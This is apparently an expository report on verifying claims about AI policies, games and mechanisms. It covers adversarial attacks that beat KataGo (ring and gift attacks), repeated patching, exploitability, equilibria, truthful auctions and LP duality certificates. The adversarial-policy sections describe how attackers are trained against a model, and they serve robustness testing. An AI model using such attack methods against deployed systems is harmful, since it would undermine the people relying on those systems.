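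Go programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. The attacking program instead played against KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

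The first attack used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attack lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack, which lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Training this attack took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original program with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

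The ring attack plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. In the games it wins against KataGo, KataGo usually estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. For much of that time, the estimate may have been right about the position and wrong only about how KataGo would play from there.

Many players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either flaw before. So years of ordinary use are weak evidence that a policy never fails. People could copy the ring attack once it was known. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

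### Patches and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the old attack won none of 50 games against the newest network at 32 visits. After further training, the attack won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attacks against each. The defences were more training on ring positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

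| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, after a year of training on ring positions | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| the same | "gift", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on positions from the two attacks above | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
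| the same | ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The separately trained attack in the fifth row won only 4% of games once the program had 4,096 visits, and further training stopped improving it. But every defended program lost to some new attack. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, so a company that shows its patched system beating last year's attack has given very little evidence that the system can withstand a new one. The approver should ask for a new attack, trained against the patched version.

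These win rates were measured against networks from 2022 to 2024 and may not hold for later ones. The same pattern has appeared outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. After the network trained on the attacks, the attacker's success rate fell from 91.2% to 16.2%. A newly trained attacker then found a different weakness.

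No one yet knows whether enough rounds of patching would make KataGo safe. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training could make attacks impractical, since patched networks already took more computation to beat. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find a variety of attacks with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, a method called MADRID that searches for situations in which a policy does badly and does so without training an attacker.

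Some flaws are easier to find because the attacker can search for them directly. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests a model that continues a board game by predicting the next move. In one attack, the attacker always picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. If the model then makes an illegal move, the list of moves so far is a short proof that the claim "this model always plays legally" is false, and anyone with the model and the rules can check it.

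### Policies that toss coins

Many systems choose their responses partly at random. A single loss then shows only that the policy can lose, and the maker will usually claim something weaker, such as "no opponent beats this policy in more than 1% of games".

The approver could fix the random numbers in advance, which makes the policy deterministic again. This is useful for replaying a game, but it can ruin the policy if the opponent learns the numbers. *Concurrent Reachability Games* gives the example of a player who throws a snowball at one of two windows in each round while the other player chooses where to stand. If the thrower follows a deterministic rule, the other player has a strategy for dodging forever. If the thrower tosses a coin each time, the other player will eventually be hit, and the chance of surviving 20 rounds is about one in a million.

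Random choices also give the opponent something to react to. In the small formula, suppose the policy sets b by tossing a coin, while an opponent sets a and c and wins if the formula is true. The opponent can always win if it sees b before choosing c, but can win at most half the time if it fixes both values in advance. A full plan of attack must therefore include a response to each possible series of tosses, and 60 tosses can come out in 2^60 ways.

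In *Games against nature*, Papadimitriou (1985) showed that when one player moves at random, deciding whether the other can win with probability at least 1/2 is PSPACE-complete. In an attack on a randomized policy, the policy is the random player and the opponent is the other. So finding the best attack can be as hard as judging a position, even though the policy is fixed.

Checking a particular attack is still easy if the attack is a program, because the approver can let it play and count its wins. With 973 wins in 1,000 games, the true win rate is probably within about one percentage point of 97.3%. Wang and colleagues also ran KataGo at ten million visits, where the ring attack won 72% of only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Either result easily refutes "at most 1%".

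### Long games and expensive policies

A lost game is a short proof that a policy is flawed only if the game is short. The opponent can treat a deterministic policy's replies as a known part of the environment, so an attack is a plan that ends in the policy's defeat. Finding such a plan is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps has no limit, as in other planning problems, and even the shortest plan may be exponentially long.

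| Claim | Polynomially many moves | No limit on moves, state of polynomial size |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy never loses from this position | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| This deterministic policy never loses | coNP | PSPACE |
| No opponent beats this randomized policy with more than a given probability | PSPACE | EXPTIME |

(The table gives upper bounds and assumes that both sides can see the whole state. If the policy is a finite machine with few states, a program can simply check them all.)

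An approver can restore short proofs of flaws by requiring the system to restart with an empty memory after, say, 100 turns. This works only if the system's environment resets too. If an assistant forgets each conversation but leaves files on a server, an opponent can use them to continue an attack in the next session.

The policy must also be fast to run. At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so replaying 100 of its moves takes more than four days. If the program starts each search from scratch and repeats its choices exactly, the approver can save time by giving each recorded position to a different machine. A single position where KataGo's move differs from the record then shows that the record is wrong.

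The same network with a larger search budget is a different policy. The ring attack's win rate fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 72% at ten million, so an approval should specify the search budget.

A system that consults a live database is not a fixed policy, because the answers can change between runs. The approver can ask for a log of the answers and rerun the system with them. Alternatively, the claim can cover every answer the database might give, as though the opponent controlled the database. This stronger claim still has only one kind of quantifier, because "for every answer" merges with "for every move by the opponent".

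### A worst case that somebody computed

A failed attack doesn't show that all attacks fail, so the approver wants a figure that no opponent can exceed. Researchers have calculated one for a form of poker.

The value of a game is the average result that best play guarantees. A strategy's exploitability is that value minus the strategy's average result against the opponent that does best against it. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors for one dollar a round, choosing rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of ten cents a round. No other strategy gains more. The game's value is zero, so the program's exploitability is ten cents a round.

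*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presents a nearly unbeatable strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Finding it took 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. The game has about 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, and at each one the strategy gives a probability for every available action.

Once the strategy is fixed, finding the best opponent is a problem for one player. A program can work backwards from the ends of the game and choose the opponent's most profitable action at each decision, using only what the opponent can see. Researchers had long thought this infeasible for a game of this size. Bowling and colleagues used a faster method based on the structure of the hidden cards, and tested their program on small games. For the full game, they measured an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per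 game. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, so if it is one dollar, the best opponent gains about a tenth of a cent per game.

To judge whether that is small enough, they imagined someone who plays this best counter-strategy without a mistake, 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million games. Because of luck, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so even after all those games this player would have at least a one in 20 chance of not being ahead.

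The guarantee covers every opponent, including ones nobody has thought of, but it applies only to this game and only on average, so the strategy can still lose any single hand. The figure also doesn't show how much the strategy would win from a weak player.

No such calculation is possible for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. An attack's win rate gives only a lower bound on exploitability. The ring attack won 97.3% of its games, so KataGo was at least that exploitable. If the attack had failed, the approver would still have had no upper bound.

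### Is there always a policy to ask for?

Since claims about policies are easier to refute, an approver might accept a claim about a position only if it comes with a policy that can be run. This requirement would rule out some true claims unless PSPACE collapses to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

To see why, suppose that whenever the proponent can win the game for a quantified Boolean formula, some circuit of polynomial size plays a winning strategy. Then these two statements are equivalent:

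1. The proponent can win.
2. There is a small circuit C such that for every sequence of moves by the challenger, C wins.

If the proponent can win, the assumption provides a small circuit C that plays a winning strategy. If not, the challenger has a counter-strategy that beats every strategy, so no small circuit can win. The proponent can therefore win exactly when some small circuit C beats every list of challenger moves. This is a Σ2 claim because it has only two quantifier blocks, and checking a given C against a given list of moves takes a single game. Deciding quantified Boolean formulas is PSPACE-complete, so all of PSPACE would be in Σ2.

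The argument goes back to a 1980 paper by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton. Their main result, as *Favorite Theorems* (2006) explains, is that if polynomial-size circuits can solve every problem in NP, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. They also prove a similar result for PSPACE. Arora and Barak prove the NP version the same way in *Computational Complexity* (2007), replacing "for every x there is a y" with "there is a circuit such that for every x, the circuit's y passes".

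*On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems* notes the stronger consequence that PSPACE equals MA if polynomial-size circuits can decide every problem in PSPACE. MA is the class of problems for which a prover sends one short string and a checker tests it in polynomial time using coin tosses. If PSPACE equaled MA, every true claim about a position would have something close to a certificate, which few theorists expect.

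The argument needs only one small winning strategy per winnable game. A winnable game may have many winning strategies, and one of them may be as simple as "set c to the opposite of b", even though most rules for choosing replies need enormous circuits. Arora and Barak show that for n ≥ 100, almost all functions from n bits to one bit need circuits with at least 2^n/(10n) gates, which is more than 10^27 for n = 100.

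The theorem doesn't identify which positions lack a small policy, and it doesn't apply to a single board of fixed size. A small policy can also exist without anyone being able to find it. So a company's failure to deliver a policy is only weak evidence against its claim about the position.

### Which claim deployment needs

If a hospital is going to use a particular rostering program, the person approving it needs to judge the claim about that program. Even if a good reassignment exists for every set of absences, posts will stay empty on days when the program fails to find one. The same applies to an AI agent that will deal with a company's customers. One transcript in which the agent gives away a password is enough to reject it, whether or not a safer agent is possible.

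The claim about the position matters when people commit now and choose the responder later. A hospital that fixes its staff numbers for the year may not yet know which program or manager will write the rosters. It needs to know that a good reassignment will exist, and it can work out how to find one later.

An approver who judges only the policy must repeat the work whenever the maker changes the network, the search budget or the tools. A failure is also harder to interpret. If the program leaves a post empty when Ann, Bob and Carol are away, it may have a bug, or the hospital may have too few qualified staff. Fixing the program helps only in the first case, so the approver has to go back to the claim about the position.

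Handovers also need separate approval. If an unbeatable policy hands over to a human mid-game, the human can still avoid losing but may not see how. The approver should test the people who will take over, starting from positions that the policy reaches.

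## Checking equilibria and incentive compatibility

A navigation app assigns routes to 30 drivers, and its maker claims that no driver could get home sooner by switching routes. Each driver cares only about their own journey and takes the other 29 routes as given, so the claim has no single opponent.

An assignment like this, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy, is a Nash equilibrium. The list of every player's strategy is called a profile. A profile is pure if every player picks a single action, and mixed if some choose at random.

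"This pure profile is an equilibrium" means that for every player and every other action, switching to that action doesn't raise the player's payoff. In a routing game, a flaw in this claim is a driver with a faster route, and the approver can confirm it by calculating that driver's travel time on both routes.

If 30 drivers each have two possible routes, a full table of travel times has 30 entries for each of 2^30 combinations, or about 32 billion numbers. A traffic model that computes them can be a short program. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012) study games with such short descriptions in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*. In their circuit games, circuits compute the payoffs from everyone's actions.

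### Pure equilibria

With two routes per driver, the approver only has to try 30 switches. If an action is a long string of bits, there are too many alternatives to try, and checking whether a pure profile is an equilibrium is coNP-complete. Schoenebeck and Vadhan show this with a one-player game in which the player can take a payoff of 0 or choose an input to a circuit C and receive C's output. Taking the 0 is an equilibrium exactly when C never outputs 1. The drivers' game remains easy to check even if each driver has millions of possible routes, because a shortest-path algorithm finds the best one quickly.

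A circuit game has a pure equilibrium if some profile satisfies the equilibrium condition, so deciding whether one exists puts an existential quantifier in front of the check for a single profile. Schoenebeck and Vadhan prove that this problem is Σ2-complete, even for two players with opposed interests. Their reduction starts from a claim that "there is an x such that for every y, C(x, y) = 1". Player 1 picks an x or passes, and player 2 picks a y or passes. Player 1 wins if exactly one of them passes, or if neither does and C(x, y) = 1. Otherwise player 2 wins. The table shows the winner when x and y are single bits and C tests whether they are equal.

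| | y = 0 | y = 1 | player 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | player 1 | player 2 | player 1 |
| x = 1 | player 2 | player 1 | player 1 |
| player 1 passes | player 1 | player 1 | player 2 |

In a pure equilibrium, the loser cannot win by switching moves. If player 1 is losing, they can always win by switching, either by passing against a y or by picking an x against a pass. So the loser must be player 2, in a row where player 1 wins whatever player 2 does. Such a row exists exactly when some x works for every y. Here there is no pure equilibrium, because no x equals both 0 and 1. If C tested "x or y" instead, player 1 would win everywhere in the row x = 1, and that row would contain an equilibrium.

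Alvarez, Gabarro and Serna (2005), in *Pure Nash equilibria in games with a large number of actions*, independently found that the difficulty of deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists depends on the number of players and the number of actions. With many players and a few actions each, the problem is only NP-complete, because the approver can check a proposed equilibrium quickly. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, showed that it stays NP-complete even if each player's payoff depends on at most three others.

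The opposite claim, that no pure equilibrium exists, means that for every profile some player has a profitable switch. The obvious evidence is an exponentially long list with one such switch for each profile. If each player has only a few actions, a critic can refute a false claim by naming an equilibrium. In a general circuit game, the critic would also have to prove that no player can gain by switching.

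For some games, a general argument from Rosenthal in 1973 proves that an equilibrium exists. Suppose each road's travel time depends only on how many drivers use it. For each road with k drivers, add up the times it would take with 1, 2, ..., k drivers, and then add the totals for all the roads. If a driver switches routes and saves five minutes, this sum falls by exactly five minutes. The drivers can't keep making such switches forever, so they must eventually reach an equilibrium, although finding one can still be hard.

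Weakening the equilibrium condition doesn't make equilibria easy to find in general. *The Computational Intractability of Not Worst Responding* (2026) shows that it is NP-hard to find a strategy profile in which no player has chosen their worst response to the others.

### Mixed equilibria

Nash proved that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, so the approver doesn't need to check that one exists. But checking a mixed profile can be harder than checking a pure one, because the approver has to compare average payoffs. If all 30 drivers toss coins to choose their routes, one driver's average travel time depends on about a billion combinations.

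Schoenebeck and Vadhan turn this into a hardness proof. Player 1 can take a payoff of 1/2 or receive the output of a circuit C, whose input bits are the other players' coin tosses. Choosing the circuit is player 1's best option exactly when C outputs 1 on at least half of its inputs. There is only one possible switch, but to decide whether it raises player 1's payoff, the approver has to count the inputs that C accepts. The problem is complete for P^#P, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an oracle that counts satisfying assignments. By Toda's theorem, this class contains the whole polynomial hierarchy.

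An approver who doesn't mind missing very small gains can estimate average payoffs by sampling. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, about 15,000 simulated plays are enough to tell a gain of 0.05 from no gain with 99% confidence, however many players there are. If the players have too many actions to test, a critic can name one switch of action and the approver can sample its payoff.

| Game | Is this pure profile an equilibrium? | Does a pure equilibrium exist? | Is this mixed profile an equilibrium? |
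|---|---|---|---|
| all payoffs listed in a table | P | P | P |
| each payoff depends on at most three other players | P | NP-complete | P |
| circuit game, many players with two actions each | P | NP-complete | P^#P-complete |
| circuit game, two players with many actions each | coNP-complete | Σ2-complete | coNP-complete |

(The last column allows at most a tiny error. In the second row, small tables list the payoffs.)

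For games in the first row, software can produce a formal proof. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) analyses a competitive trading card game from a table of win rates. A Python program proposes equilibria and Lean checks them, so nobody needs to trust the Python program. Lean uses exact fractions, so rounding errors can't hide a small profitable switch of strategy. The proof takes the win rates as given, so the approver still has to ask where they came from.

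### Protection against coalitions

Suppose two petrol stations both charge a low price. Neither would gain by raising its price alone, but both would gain by raising their prices together. This cannot happen in a strong Nash equilibrium, where no group of players can all gain by changing their actions together.

With 30 players and three actions each, there are 60 ways for one player to switch but about 206 trillion ways for a group to do so. A flaw still has a short proof, since a critic only has to name the group and its new actions. Gottlob and colleagues prove that checking a strong equilibrium is coNP-complete and that deciding whether one exists is Σ2-complete. Both results hold even when each player depends on at most three others, a case in which checking an ordinary pure equilibrium is easy. *Bounding the Uncertainty of Graphical Games* (Greco, 2012) finds that stronger equilibrium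 conditions also lead to problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when players can use mixed strategies.

### Telling the truth in an auction

A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome and, often, payments. It is incentive compatible, or truthful, if no participant can gain by misreporting. This means that for every participant, every true value, every set of reports by the others and every misreport, reporting the truth leaves the participant at least as well off as the misreport. All four quantifiers are "for every", so they merge into one block. If the mechanism runs in polynomial time and the reports have polynomial length, the claim is in coNP.

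In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to Ann and her only rival bids 6. Ann gains nothing if she wins by bidding 10, but she could win with a bid of 7 and gain 3. Her value, the rival's bid and the bid of 7 are enough to prove that the auction isn't incentive compatible, and the approver can confirm this by running it twice, once for each of Ann's bids.

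In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the highest rival bid is 6, Ann pays 6 whether she bids 10 or 7. Her bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays, since the price is the highest rival bid. She wants to win if her value is above that price and lose if it is below, and bidding her true value gives her the outcome she wants in each case. If her value equals the price, she gains nothing whether she wins or loses.

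This proof covers any number of bidders and all possible bids. Testing every case would take far longer, because even ten bidders with whole-number values and bids from 0 to 100 give about 10^22 combinations of one bidder's true value, that bidder's misreport and the other nine bids.

The second-price rule doesn't prevent collusion. Ann's rival could agree to bid 0 in return for a share of the 6 that Ann would save. People may also misreport when it doesn't help them. In *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2015) cite a study of a truthful system that matches psychology students in Israel to graduate programmes. Nearly 20% of applicants obviously misrepresented their preferences. An approver who needs honest reports therefore has to find out whether participants believe that honest reporting is in their interest.

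### Where the second quantifier comes back

Some mechanisms must solve a hard problem to choose an outcome. In an auction where people bid on bundles of items, for example, finding the allocation with the highest total value is NP-hard. To show that a bidder can gain by misreporting under a rule that always picks the best allocation, a critic must show which allocation is best under the true report and which is best under the misreport. Both require showing that no other allocation is better, so the claim that the rule is truthful is in Π2.

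A general proof makes this unnecessary for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which picks the best allocation and charges each winner the loss their presence causes the others. With a single item, VCG is the second-price auction. The proof shows that VCG is always truthful, provided that it finds the best allocation.

A fast shortcut for allocating items can break incentive compatibility. Suppose Ann values items A and B together at 10, Bob values A at 7 and Carol values B at 7. A program that accepts the highest bid first gives both items to Ann. Without her, Bob and Carol would have received a total value of 14, so the VCG formula charges her 14. She loses 4 and would have done better to bid 0. Since the program is fast, the approver can confirm this flaw by running it twice, with Ann bidding 10 and then 0.

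Other payments can make a greedy method truthful. One version ranks bids by average value per item and charges each winner the lowest bid that would still have won. It is truthful if each bidder wants only one particular bundle. *EconCSLib* (2026), a library of economic theorems in Lean, includes a checked proof of this. Lean can check that a proof is correct, but somebody still has to check that it proves the right statement. An AI judge rated 31 of the 39 Lean statements for the original paper as matching it and eight as not matching, and the project treats those eight as conditional results. The status page records no human sign-off.

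A second quantifier also appears when a claim is about what participants will do under a rule that isn't truthful. "In every equilibrium, the item goes to the person who values it most" means that for every profile, either the right person gets the item or somebody can gain by switching. To refute it, a critic must name a bad profile and prove that it is an equilibrium. Proving that is easy if the participants have few actions, but it can be as hard as any coNP problem if they have many.

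The claim that no truthful mechanism earns more than a given mechanism has the same structure. Every mechanism that earns more must allow a profitable misreport. A critic can propose a mechanism that earns more but then has to prove that it is truthful. This assumes that mechanisms have short descriptions and that the approver can calculate their revenue quickly. Myerson found the optimal mechanism for selling a single item in 1981, under standard assumptions, but researchers have few such results for several items.

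Experiments can suggest what to prove. In *Data Market Design through Deep Learning* (2023), neural networks learned how to sell information to two competing buyers. The learned designs suggested the form of the best mechanism, which the researchers then proved optimal. Without such a proof, an upper bound on revenue can still show how much room for improvement remains. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) mentions recent work that certifies such bounds through duality.

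### Machine-checked and easily checked mechanisms

Barthe and colleagues treat truthfulness as a relation between two runs of the same program. The participant reports the truth in the first run and anything in the second, and the proof must show that the payoff in the first run is at least as high. Writing the proof can take expert work, but a program can check it quickly, so the participants don't need to understand it.

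They used this approach to verify VCG and a much more complex mechanism by Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian, which turns any allocation algorithm into a mechanism in which honest reporting is best on average over the other participants' private values, which come from a known distribution. For each participant, the mechanism mixes the report with random values from that distribution. It then draws an equal number of random substitutes, and VCG matches the two groups. The algorithm receives the substitute matched to the participant's report. The substitutes have the same distribution as honest reports, so each participant can predict what the others' inputs will look like on average. VCG then makes honesty the best choice in the matching.

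Automatic solvers proved all but three of the required facts, and the team proved the other three with interactive tools. The verified version assumes that the mechanism can calculate exact averages. A real implementation would usually have to estimate them, and the proof doesn't cover the resulting errors.

Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, instead restrict mechanisms to a form that an algorithm can check. In their example, people report where they live along a street, and the mechanism chooses where to put a facility that everyone wants nearby. Averaging the reports isn't truthful. If people live at 0, 0 and 9, the average is 3, but the person at 9 can move the facility to 9 by reporting 27. Taking the median is truthful, because a person can only move it further from their own home by misreporting.

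Brânzei and Procaccia write each mechanism for placing a facility as a decision tree that compares people's reports and then outputs a weighted average of them. For each person and each pair of leaves, they use a linear program to search for a misreport that moves the outcome from the first leaf to the second and brings the facility closer to that person. The check takes polynomial time in the size of the tree.

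The restriction can greatly increase the total distance that people travel. The median minimizes this distance, but its decision tree is too big when the number of people n is large. The best deterministic truthful trees of polynomial size can only guarantee a total distance within a factor of about n/log n of the minimum. Random choices can nearly eliminate this increase. A mechanism that takes the median of a random sample can get within any fixed percentage of the minimum on average, and it is truthful whichever sample it draws. An approver who accepts the short general proof for the median can use the median itself and reach the minimum.

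### Learned auctions

Since the best auctions for several items are mostly unknown, researchers have trained neural networks to design them. RegretNet, introduced by Dütting and colleagues, uses one network to allocate the items and another to set the payments. Its training rewards revenue and penalizes regret, the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting. For bidder i with true value v_i, the average regret is

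E[max over r of u_i(r, v_−i) − u_i(v_i, v_−i)],

where r is the report, v_−i are the other bidders' values, and u_i is bidder i's payoff, calculated with the true value v_i.

As *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) explains, RegretNet estimates the maximum by gradient descent, which starts from some misreport and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the gain. The search may stop before it reaches the maximum. In the first-price example, Ann's bid of 7 shows that her regret is at least 3, but her actual regret is almost 4, since she could bid just above 6. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret Towards Reliable Regret Estimation* (2026) warns that badly chosen search settings can make the estimates systematically too low, so an auction looks truthful when it isn't.

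An average can also hide rare but large gains. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) uses RegretNet as a baseline and tolerates an estimated regret of up to 0.0001. An average of 0.0001 could come from a single case in 10,000 with a gain of 1, and a bidder who knows when that case arises can wait for it. The approver should ask for the average gain, the largest gain found, and the misreport that produced it.

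*MenuNet* (2026) assigns students to schools using a design that avoids the search for misreports. For each student, a neural network uses everyone else's reports to produce a menu of chances at different schools, and the mechanism then applies the student's own ranking to that menu. A student's report can't change the menu, so a false ranking can't help. The second-price auction is truthful for the same reason, since Ann's bid can't change the price she faces.

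The approver therefore only needs to confirm that the code never feeds a student's own report into that student's menu, which doesn't require understanding the network. The proof doesn't cover how good the assignments are. MenuNet is trained to reduce envy between students and the number of wasted places, and the approver has to measure how well it does both.

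## Proving optimality with duality and convexity

A planning program outputs a plan for a workshop to make three batches of tables and one batch of chairs, with the claim that no other plan earns more. This claim covers every possible plan, much as the claim that an auction is truthful covers every possible misreport. The second-price auction happened to have rules that allowed a short general proof, but for planning problems like the workshop's, a true claim of optimality always has a short proof.

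### A proof made of multipliers

Let x be the number of batches of tables and y the number of batches of chairs. A batch of tables earns 3 and a batch of chairs earns 2. The workshop wants to maximize 3x + 2y, with x and y at least 0, subject to limits on labour, wood and machine time:

- x + y ≤ 4
- x + 3y ≤ 6
- x ≤ 3

The plan x = 3, y = 1 respects the limits and earns 11. To show that nothing earns more, double the first limit and add the third:

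2(x + y) + x ≤ 2·4 + 3, or 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

Every permitted plan satisfies this inequality. The approver needs only the multipliers 2, 0 and 1, and it doesn't matter how the program found them. (Two thirds of the second limit plus seven thirds of the third would prove the same thing.)

The workshop's problem is a linear program, which means maximizing c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where x is now the whole list of quantities. Take a list u of multipliers, none of them negative, such that the combined limits count each quantity at least as heavily as the profit does, so Aᵀu ≥ c. Then for every permitted x,

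c·x ≤ (Aᵀu)·x = u·(Ax) ≤ u·b.

The first step works because x ≥ 0 and the last because u ≥ 0. This result is called weak duality. The dual is the linear program that finds the multipliers with the lowest bound u·b. By strong duality, if the original problem has an optimum, the dual has one too, with the same value. Some best list of multipliers always has polynomial length, so it is a certificate.

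Small errors in the multipliers do little harm. If a solver outputs 2.01, 0 and 1, the bound rises to 11.04 but is still valid. An approver who distrusts the solver's rounding can recompute the bound from the multipliers using exact fractions.

A related result, Farkas's lemma, covers claims that no plan exists. Either some x ≥ 0 satisfies Ax ≤ b, or some u ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀu ≥ 0 and u·b < 0, but never both. Suppose the owner demands a profit of at least 12, written as −3x − 2y ≤ −12. Adding this to twice the first limit plus the third gives 0 ≤ −1, so no plan can meet the demand.

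### Removing a quantifier

Duality turns "for every plan, the profit is at most 11" into "there are multipliers that prove this bound". This can reduce a claim with two quantifiers to a claim with one.

Suppose a firm orders 3 tonnes of steel and 2 tonnes of copper, and x and y are now the price rises per tonne, with the same three limits as before. The extra cost is 3x + 2y, so the same multipliers prove that it never exceeds 11. Now take the claim "there is an order that meets our needs such that for every permitted price rise, the extra cost is at most 11". This claim is in NP, even though it is written in Σ2 form, because the "for every" can be replaced by a second "there exists": "there are an order that meets our needs and multipliers that prove its extra cost is at most 11".

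The replacement works because finding the worst price rise is a linear program. If the adversary must raise each price fully or not at all, the second quantifier may return. This fits what Goerigk and colleagues found about adversaries who can spread partial cost increases over many items.

### Certificates for both answers

In the 1960s Jack Edmonds argued that theorists should look for "good characterizations", in which "yes" and "no" answers both have certificates. A problem with such a characterization is in both NP and coNP. "Can the workshop earn at least 12?" is an example, since a plan would prove "yes" and multipliers prove "no".

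Another example is how much water a network of pipes can deliver.

| Pipe | Capacity | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| source to A | 5 | 4 |
| source to B | 2 | 2 |
| A to B | 1 | 1 |
| A to town | 3 | 3 |
| B to town | 6 | 3 |

The town receives 6 units. It can't receive more, because all the water has to cross a line drawn around the source and A, and the three pipes that cross this line (source to B, A to B, and A to town) can carry only 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. A line like this is called a cut. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest flow always equals the capacity of the smallest cut, so if a claim that the network can't deliver more is true, some cut proves it.

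A good characterization doesn't guarantee a fast way to find the certificates. The question of whether a number has a factor between 2 and k has a good characterization, because the full list of prime factors settles it either way, but RSA encryption relies on that list being hard to find. Parity games also have certificates for both answers.

Flaws in the roster claim have short proofs for the same reason. Suppose only five people are qualified for the three posts in intensive care, and three of them, Ann, Bob and Carol, are away. Two people can't fill three posts, so no reassignment exists. A critic can give the approver the three absent names and the three posts, and the approver only has to look up who is qualified.

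Philip Hall proved in 1935 that a one-to-one assignment can fill all the posts exactly when every group of posts has at least as many qualified people as posts. The claim "for every set of absences there is a reassignment" therefore means the same as "for every set of absences and every group of posts, enough qualified people remain". The second version has no "there exists", so a flaw can be written in at most 70 bits, 40 to record which staff are absent and 30 to record which posts are in the group. The manager can also see from the flaw what to fix, in this case by training a sixth person for intensive care.

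### Local evidence in convex problems

Linear programs are one kind of convex problem, in which examining the area around one point can settle a claim about every point. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph.

Suppose we want to minimize a convex function f over a convex set, and no point near x is better than x. Could some distant point z be better? Go a small fraction t of the way from x to z. Convexity gives

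f(x + t(z − x)) ≤ (1 − t)·f(x) + t·f(z) < f(x).

This holds however small t is, so there would be better points right next to x, which contradicts the assumption.

For a smooth convex function, the approver doesn't even need to search the neighbourhood. The gradient ∇f(x) lists the slopes at x, and every z satisfies

f(z) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(z − x).

If the gradient is zero, x is optimal. If it is small, the formula still limits how far the value at x can be from the best possible value. For instance, if the gradient has length 0.001 and no permitted point is more than 100 units from x, the difference is at most 0.1.

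Without convexity, a point can have zero slope and a lower value than every nearby point without being the global minimum. The function 3x⁴ + 4x³ − 12x² has such a point at x = 1, where its value is −5, but its value at x = −2 is −32.

The approver therefore needs evidence that the problem is convex, which can be hard to check. Ahmadi and colleagues proved in 2013 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a polynomial of degree four is convex. In practice, engineers build their models from parts they know are convex, using rules that preserve convexity, and the approver can check the construction. Convexity also makes it easier to draw conclusions from a random sample of a problem's constraints.

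### When the quantifiers can change places

In some games, random choices make "there is a patch for every attack" equivalent to "there is one patch for all attacks".

Take the server whose remote login can be on or off. The table gives the chance that each attack succeeds.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| login on | 1 | 0 |
| login off | 0 | 1/2 |

Suppose the company turns the login on at random one third of the time. Attack A then succeeds with probability 1/3, and so does attack B, since 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3. The company can't do better, because an attacker who chooses A one third of the time and B two thirds of the time succeeds with probability 1/3 against either setting.

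Von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) says that this always works in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss. If p is the company's mix of settings, q is the attacker's mix of attacks and M is the table, then

min over p of max over q of p·Mq = max over q of min over p of p·Mq.

If, for every mix of attacks, some setting keeps the success rate at or below v, then a single mix of settings does so against every attack. The two sides' problems are dual linear programs, so their optimal mixes together prove the game's value to an approver.

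The guarantee holds only if the attacker can't see the current setting before choosing an attack, and it covers only a single attempt. If the company draws a new setting for each attempt, an attacker who tries ten times has a 98% chance of getting in at least once.

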